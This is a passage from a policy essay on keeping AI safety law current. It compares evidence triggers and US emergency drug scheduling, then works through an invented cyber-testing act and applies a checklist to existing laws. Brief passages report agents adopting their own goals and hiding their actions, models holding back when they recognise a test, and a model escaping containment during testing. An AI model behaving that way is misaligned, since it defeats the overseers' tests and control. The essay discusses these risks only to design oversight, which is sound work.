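A trigger also needs recent evidence. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by about a hundred experts with the backing of some 30 governments, comes out roughly once a year, and its first two editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. Between those editions, its chair, Yoshua Bengio, and his colleagues published two short "Key Updates", one in October 2025 on new capabilities and their implications for risk, and one in November on technical safeguards and risk management. An official drafting rules that December could use an update a few weeks old instead of the January review.

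Scientists can also respond to a single event. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* with its first brief on 21 September, about two months after the Hugging Face break-in. The panel, which has 40 members from all regions, released the brief unedited so that world leaders would have it at that week's UN meetings. It separated what had happened from what might happen with more capable systems, which is a good way to publish early without overclaiming. It blamed neglected basic security, but was more concerned that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do.

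The UK's AI Security Institute was even quicker with Claude Mythos Preview, publishing its hacking tests in the same month that Anthropic announced the model. It could do this because it already had the simulated networks, the staff and an arrangement for access. The tests covered only one kind of danger, but anyone responsible for a company network could use the result immediately.

None of these publications obliges a regulator to do anything. A legislature could easily change that by naming the sources a regulator must respond to. For example, it could give an agency 30 days to decide whether a new finding from the national testing institute calls for a change to the list of required tests. The institute would then need a legal right to access developers' models, because a developer could otherwise avoid the trigger by declining to share its model.

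### Emergency drug scheduling

Since 1984, American drug law has combined a fast order for banning a drug with a slower full procedure. At the time, chemists were slightly altering banned drugs and selling the new versions legally while the government completed the full procedure for banning them. That procedure requires a scientific and medical evaluation by the health department, an assessment of eight factors and an opportunity for a hearing.

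Congress therefore let the attorney general temporarily place a substance in the most restrictive category to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The attorney general delegated this power to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which has to consider only three of the eight factors: the history and pattern of abuse, its scale, and the risk to public health. The DEA must give 30 days' public notice and consider any comments from the health department. The order lasts two years, and the DEA can extend it by one more if it has begun the full procedure. If the DEA does not finish that procedure in time, the ban ends.

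The notice period has prevented at least one hasty ban. In August 2016 the DEA announced it would use the emergency power to ban the main active compounds in kratom, a plant from Southeast Asia that many people take for pain. Thousands of users and dozens of members of Congress objected, and in October the agency withdrew its plan and asked for public comments and a scientific evaluation.

The time limit has worked less well. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily banned a whole class of substances related to fentanyl, an opioid that kills tens of thousands of people a year. It defined the class by chemical structure so that sellers could not evade the ban with another small change. When the two years ran out, Congress extended the order by statute, and kept extending it until it made the ban permanent in July 2025. By then the emergency ban had lasted more than seven years without going through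 the full procedure. Scientists complained throughout that it made the substances harder to study, including any that might be harmless or useful.

The statute bars courts from directly reviewing a temporary order, though the Supreme Court noted in *Touby v. United States* (1991) that a defendant can still challenge the order in a criminal case. That would be a poor model for AI, because a developer would have to break the order and risk punishment to find out whether it was lawful.

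The drug procedure is still more complete than either of the AI ones:

| | AI Act alert | US action of 12 June | Emergency drug scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as evidence | Any facts the panel thinks relevant | Nothing published | Pattern and scale of abuse, risk to public health |
| Who raises the alarm | Scientific panel | Apparently another company | DEA |
| Level | "Reason to suspect" a concrete risk | Nothing published | "Imminent hazard to the public safety" |
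| What follows | The Commission may investigate | Withdrawal of the models | Temporary ban |
| Notice or deadline | None for the Commission | No public notice period | 30 days' notice |
| Time limit | None | None announced; lifted after 19 days | 2 years, plus 1 |

### Fair procedure and secrecy

People drafting AI rules can borrow the structure of the drug law but need shorter periods. Thirty days' notice is too long if a model is already helping people break into hospital computer systems, and a two-year order would span several generations of models. An emergency order might take effect at once and last 30 days, with one extension if the agency has started the full procedure. The developer should receive written reasons within a day or two and be able to go to court immediately. Its objections will often be worth hearing because it knows the model best and may be able to fix the fault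 without withdrawing the model.

The fentanyl case shows that a legislature may keep extending an order instead of making the agency do its work. The law could require a report on the agency's progress before any extension, and could bar the agency from issuing a new order against the same model on the same evidence. Drafters should also apply the order to an ability or fault, not just a product name, or a developer could evade it by releasing a slightly altered model under another name. But a broad definition can cover harmless models, so each developer needs a quick way to show that its model lacks the ability or fault.

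Some secrecy is justified. Publishing the details of a jailbreak before the developer has fixed it would help attackers, and developers who had seen a test's questions could train their models to pass it. Neither reason justifies keeping the procedure secret. The Trump administration reportedly completed its framework in early August and declined to publish it, and in October Conner still could not establish which models it covered or who was allowed to read it. A government can publish who falls under a trigger, what level activates it, who decides and how to appeal, while keeping the test questions confidential. After an emergency, it can also release the evidence once the fault is fixed, by a date set in the statute, so that outsiders can judge whether the alarm was false.

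## A worked example: drafting a testing duty that stays current

The Cyber Testing Act is an invented law, passed in January 2027 by an invented country. It requires developers of frontier models to test each model for dangerous cyber ability before release and to report the results to an AI agency. A separate institute, similar to the UK's AI Security Institute, designs the tests. The Act's drafting choices are based on real laws and measurements.

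### What goes into each layer

The statute contains the duty, the maximum penalties, the right of appeal and a definition of dangerous cyber ability that should still make sense in 2032. A model has this ability if it can, without human help, break into a network as well protected as an ordinary hospital's.

The best alternative is the "Critical" level that OpenAI uses for its own models. A model reaches it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. This is more specific, and a leading developer already works with it. But most hospitals are not hardened targets, so a model could do great damage without reaching it. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also wrote that it could not rule out that the model was Critical. The invented statute covers such doubt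 by requiring a developer that cannot rule out the ability to report the model as having it.

The agency's delegated rule sets the compute threshold, the test result that counts as dangerous, and the form of the report. The threshold starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, as in California and New York, so developers know before training whether the law will cover them. Since the law is about an ability, and models can reach that ability with less compute as training becomes more efficient, the agency will mostly have to lower the threshold. It may change the threshold by up to a factor of three a year, roughly the rate at which efficiency improves.

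The institute writes the technical standard, which lists the tests and how to run them. Tests belong in this layer because they become outdated quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. On a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, it scored 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Part of the difference may come from descriptions of the older flaws in the model's training data. The standard therefore requires the tasks to be rebuilt from recent flaws, and adds a simulated network that the institute replaces regularly.

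The standard also has to set how much computation a model may use. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text) per task to compare results over time, and that the limit understates what they can do. The institute's tests on simulated networks allow up to 100 million tokens. The invented standard uses the higher figure because attackers can use as much computation as they like.

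A drafter could avoid all this by naming no tests, as California did. SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' disclosures, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. It requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A duty like that is unlikely to go out of date. But the agency could not compare two developers' results, and a developer could choose the tests its model was most likely to pass.

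### Review dates and what happens if someone misses them

The legislature reviews the statute every five years. The agency revises its rule each 1 July, starting in 2027, and the institute publishes a new edition of the standard every January and July. Until the first edition appears, developers must use state-of-the-art tests of their own choice, so the duty can take effect before the standard is published.

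California's 2024 bill *SB 1047* would have required yearly regulations to update its definition of the models it covered, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53 requires only yearly advice on updates. The alternative is to let an agency make updates without a deadline, as the European Commission can with the AI Act's threshold. This spares the agency pointless decisions, but it also lets the agency put off a necessary one for years.

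If the agency misses 1 July, the institute's published recommendation takes effect on 1 September, within the factor-of-three limit. Critics could fairly object that this lets unelected specialists decide whom the law covers, though the agency can prevent it by making any decision, including a reasoned one to keep the old figure. Keeping the old threshold by default would be simpler for companies, but the agency would then face no consequence for being late.

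If the institute is late, the old edition stays in force for three months. After that, developers again have to choose their own tests and publish their reasons. This fallback gives both sides some reason to want the new edition.

The procedures for access to models need a date as well. The EU's detailed rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers they govern. They cover the appointment of experts, confidential information and companies' right to respond. The invented agency must publish its version before it can demand access.

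Apart from the editions of the standard, the only provision that expires is an exemption for developers with less than €500 million in yearly revenue, who need only run a short screening test until the end of 2029. After that, they must run the full set of tests unless the legislature renews the exemption. The strongest alternative is an expiry date for the whole Act. This might win over doubtful legislators, but developers could then end the duty by stalling its renewal. A drafter who needed those votes could instead offer a compulsory vote on the five-year review.

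### Triggers between the dates

Under the delegated rule, a model counts as dangerous if it takes over the test network at least once in ten attempts. One success is enough because attackers can try again after a failure. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The developer must report a dangerous result within 72 hours, the period New York allows for reporting serious incidents. The agency can then delay the release for 30 days while it checks the safeguards.

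A separate trigger applies when a test becomes too easy. If any model takes over the network in at least half of its attempts, the institute must publish a harder interim test within 60 days.

Both triggers would have worked reasonably well in 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, which would have counted as dangerous but left the test in use. The newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, which would have started work on a replacement. AISI also reports that the newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on a second network, Cooling Tower, which would have counted as dangerous too. Zero Energy would have set off both triggers as soon as the institute had its results.

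The newer version of Mythos Preview improved without a new product launch, so the duty also applies before a developer substantially modifies a released model.

Some drafters would rather give the agency a general power to act on any "serious danger", since a trigger based on network attacks would miss a model that is dangerous in another way. The invented Act includes a limited form of this power. If the institute or an incident report suggests that the rule is inadequate, the agency must decide within 14 days whether to change it, and publish its reasons.

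### Paying the staff

New York's RAISE Act offers a working model for funding. Governor Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) requires large developers to pay the new office's costs in proportional shares. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has paid its share and filed a disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years.

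The invented Act copies this and sets each developer's share by revenue. Suppose the agency and the institute need 20 specialists at €150,000 a year, plus €2 million for computers and contractors. Five large developers would then pay an average of €1 million a year each. Yearly funding from the legislature would give elected members more control and make the agency less dependent on the industry, but legislators could then end the testing by omitting one budget line, which is easier than repealing a law.

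### How old the evidence gets

The average age of the evidence is the lag plus half the review interval. The table compares the three layers with a single statute that contains everything, takes 18 months to prepare and changes every five years. The growth figures use AISI's February doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking tasks.

| | Statute | Delegated rule | Technical standard | Single five-year statute |
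|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Duty, definition, penalties, fee | Threshold, danger level, report form | Tests and how to run them | All of these |
| Lag | 18 months | 6 months | 3 months | 18 months |
| Review interval | 5 years | 1 year | 6 months | 5 years |
| Average age of evidence | 4 years | 1 year | 6 months | 4 years |
| Greatest age | 6.5 years | 1.5 years | 9 months | 6.5 years |
| Growth over the average age | Names no test or threshold | About 6-fold | About 2.4-fold | About 1,200-fold |

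The invented statute gets just as old as the single one, but its age matters less because its text does not depend on what models could do in a particular year. If the single statute took effect in January 2027, it would rest on evidence from mid-2025, before any model had completed The Last Ones, and developers would still be running its tests at the end of 2031.

A slower estimate gives the same ranking. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, that tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, growth over the average age would be about 340-fold for the single statute, 4-fold for the delegated rule and 2-fold for the standard.

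### If capability doubles twice as fast

Suppose the drafters expect a doubling time of 4.7 months and the true figure is 2.35. Something close to this happened last winter, when AISI cut its estimated doubling time by almost half. Growth over the average age would then rise to about 34-fold for the delegated rule, 6-fold for the standard, and 1.4 million-fold for the single statute. The last figure is mainly an indication that a test from 2025 would be useless.

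The single statute provides no way to adjust before 2032. In the layered design, the tests would stop being useful sooner, which would trigger interim tests more often. If the institute replaced its tests every three months and took two months to prepare each set, the tests' average age would fall to 3.5 months and growth to about 2.8-fold, close to the original plan.

The institute could probably do this for short tasks built from recent software flaws. It would struggle with whole networks, since one of them, Zero Energy, took five months to build. At the faster pace, capability would grow more than fourfold in those five months. The institute would have to begin each network before it knew how models had done on the last one, and some of its work would be out of date by the time it was finished.

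### If the legislature deadlocks

Suppose the legislature cannot agree on anything at the January 2032 review. Both laws stay in force because neither has an expiry date. The single statute's tests and threshold also stay the same. If the next review succeeds in 2037, the evidence behind them will be 11.5 years old by then.

Under the layered design, the agency and the institute keep updating their parts, and the fee keeps funding the work. An earlier deadlock, at the end of 2029, would have ended the small developers' exemption. This could be hard on a company with a harmless model, but it would give the company a good reason to lobby for a solution.

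The deadlock would do more harm if a different danger had emerged. The agency can change every detail of a cyber test, but it can't add a test for help with biological weapons, because the statute covers only cyber ability. Letting the agency require tests for new dangers would solve this, but it would also let officials impose costly duties that no legislator had voted for. The invented Act leaves the decision to cover a new danger to the legislature, even though that decision may come late.

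### If a new government wants the rule gone

A government with a majority can repeal either law. A government without one may find the layered design easier to weaken, because it can appoint the head of the agency and loosen the delegated rule. Under the single statute, it could only neglect enforcement. This is the best argument for putting numbers in a statute.

The limits in the invented Act partly offset this weakness. A hostile agency that tripled the threshold every year for four years would raise it 81-fold. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would grow 625-fold over the same period, so the law would still cover the most advanced models, though many smaller ones would fall below the threshold. The Act also bars the agency from setting the danger level above five successes in ten attempts. If the agency does nothing, the institute's recommendation takes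 effect, so a government that wants to weaken the rule has to do so openly and defend its reasons in court.

In New York, the attorney general can sue for penalties, and the new office can act against developers that fail to file an accurate disclosure statement or pay their share on time. Private parties cannot sue over violations of the law. The invented Act also bars them from suing developers, but lets them sue the agency if it misses a date or departs from the law's purpose. A determined government could still leave posts empty or appoint a compliant head of the institute. A fixed term for the head would slow such a government down, but a minister who controls hiring can still do a lot of damage without changing any rules.

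### What frequent change costs

The tests are cheap to run. Antipov (2026) reports in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run against Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Even at the typical $168 per attempt, ten attempts would cost about $1,680.

Designing the tests and adapting to them costs much more. Suppose that for each new edition, eight specialists spend five months building a network, at a total cost of €500,000, and each of five developers spends €200,000 adapting. Over five years, ten editions would cost the institute €5 million and the developers €10 million. That is €13.5 million more than a single edition, which would cost them €500,000 and €1 million. If the worst plausible attack would cause €2 billion of damage, the extra spending is worthwhile if better tests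 make the attack less likely by about 0.7 percentage points over the five years. These figures are illustrative, but a drafter could replace them with real estimates.

Companies may mind the disruption more than the cost, because a new edition could appear a week before a planned release. The invented Act therefore lets a developer use any edition that was in force 30 days before release, which means the tests could be up to ten months old instead of nine. Changing the tests also makes it harder for the agency to tell whether models have improved, so a few tasks should stay the same in every edition.

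### Where the design still breaks

The law does little about models that foreign developers release for anyone to download. In AISI's tests, the most capable open model of June 2026, GLM-5.2, trailed the best closed models in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in an earlier measurement. After a dangerous test result, hospitals therefore have perhaps half a year to improve their security before attackers can run a similar model without safeguards. The agency should immediately send such results to the people who protect networks, because the warning may do more good than the 30-day delay.

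Testing can be dangerous, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, and a law that requires hacking tests will make such tests more common. The standard therefore has to specify how developers isolate a model and what happens if it gets out. New York also requires large developers to send its office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. An invented Act that applies only before release would miss those risks, so its drafters should probably copy New York's requirement.

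A good result can also mislead. AISI's networks had no active defenders, so the results may overstate the danger to a well-guarded company. If a model recognises a test and holds back, the results would understate the danger. More frequent editions do not solve either problem.

### A checklist for existing provisions

The same questions work for existing laws. The table applies them to the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, SB 53 and the safety text of China's 15th Five-Year Plan.

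| | AI Act, general-purpose models | SB 53 | China's 15th plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which part goes out of date fastest? | Threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, chosen with GPT-4 in mind | Threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP | The three named risks |
| Who can change it without a new law? | The Commission | Nobody | The government, with approval from the party leadership and the legislature's standing committee |
| By what date must they decide? | None for the threshold | Yearly advice from January 2027, but no date for a vote | Mid-term evaluation, probably in 2028 |
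| What happens if nobody acts? | The threshold stays | The definitions stay | The text stays until 2030 |
| What permits earlier action? | Alerts from the scientific panel | Incident reports, which don't oblige the state to change the law | Monitoring and "risk early warning", with no stated level |
| Who pays the staff? | The EU budget | The state budget | Ministries and local governments |
| What could a hostile government do without a new law? | Leave the threshold or the alerts unanswered | Ignore the advice | Reinterpret the general wording |

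The AI Act is strongest on powers and weakest on dates. Under *Article 112*, the European Commission must evaluate by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and whether to increase its resources, including staffing. That evaluation is useful, but it is due two years after enforcement began.

California has the opposite arrangement. Its yearly advice must follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes, according to Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. If Congress adopted a threshold and then didn't update it, California's advice could become outdated too. SB 53's duties should last longer than the definitions because they don't name a test.

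China's plan is not meant to work as a safety rule and scores badly if judged as one. Euclera's *15th Five-Year Plan* says that yearly plans will carry out its tasks "on a rolling basis", so officials can add detail without revising the five-year plan itself. They have not yet said who would respond to an AI emergency. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, former industry minister Miao Wei has proposed an emergency system run by several departments, with regular drills. If the government adopted his proposal in a yearly plan that named an agency and set a level of danger that requires action, the five-year plan's promise of early warning would have a practical effect well before 2030.
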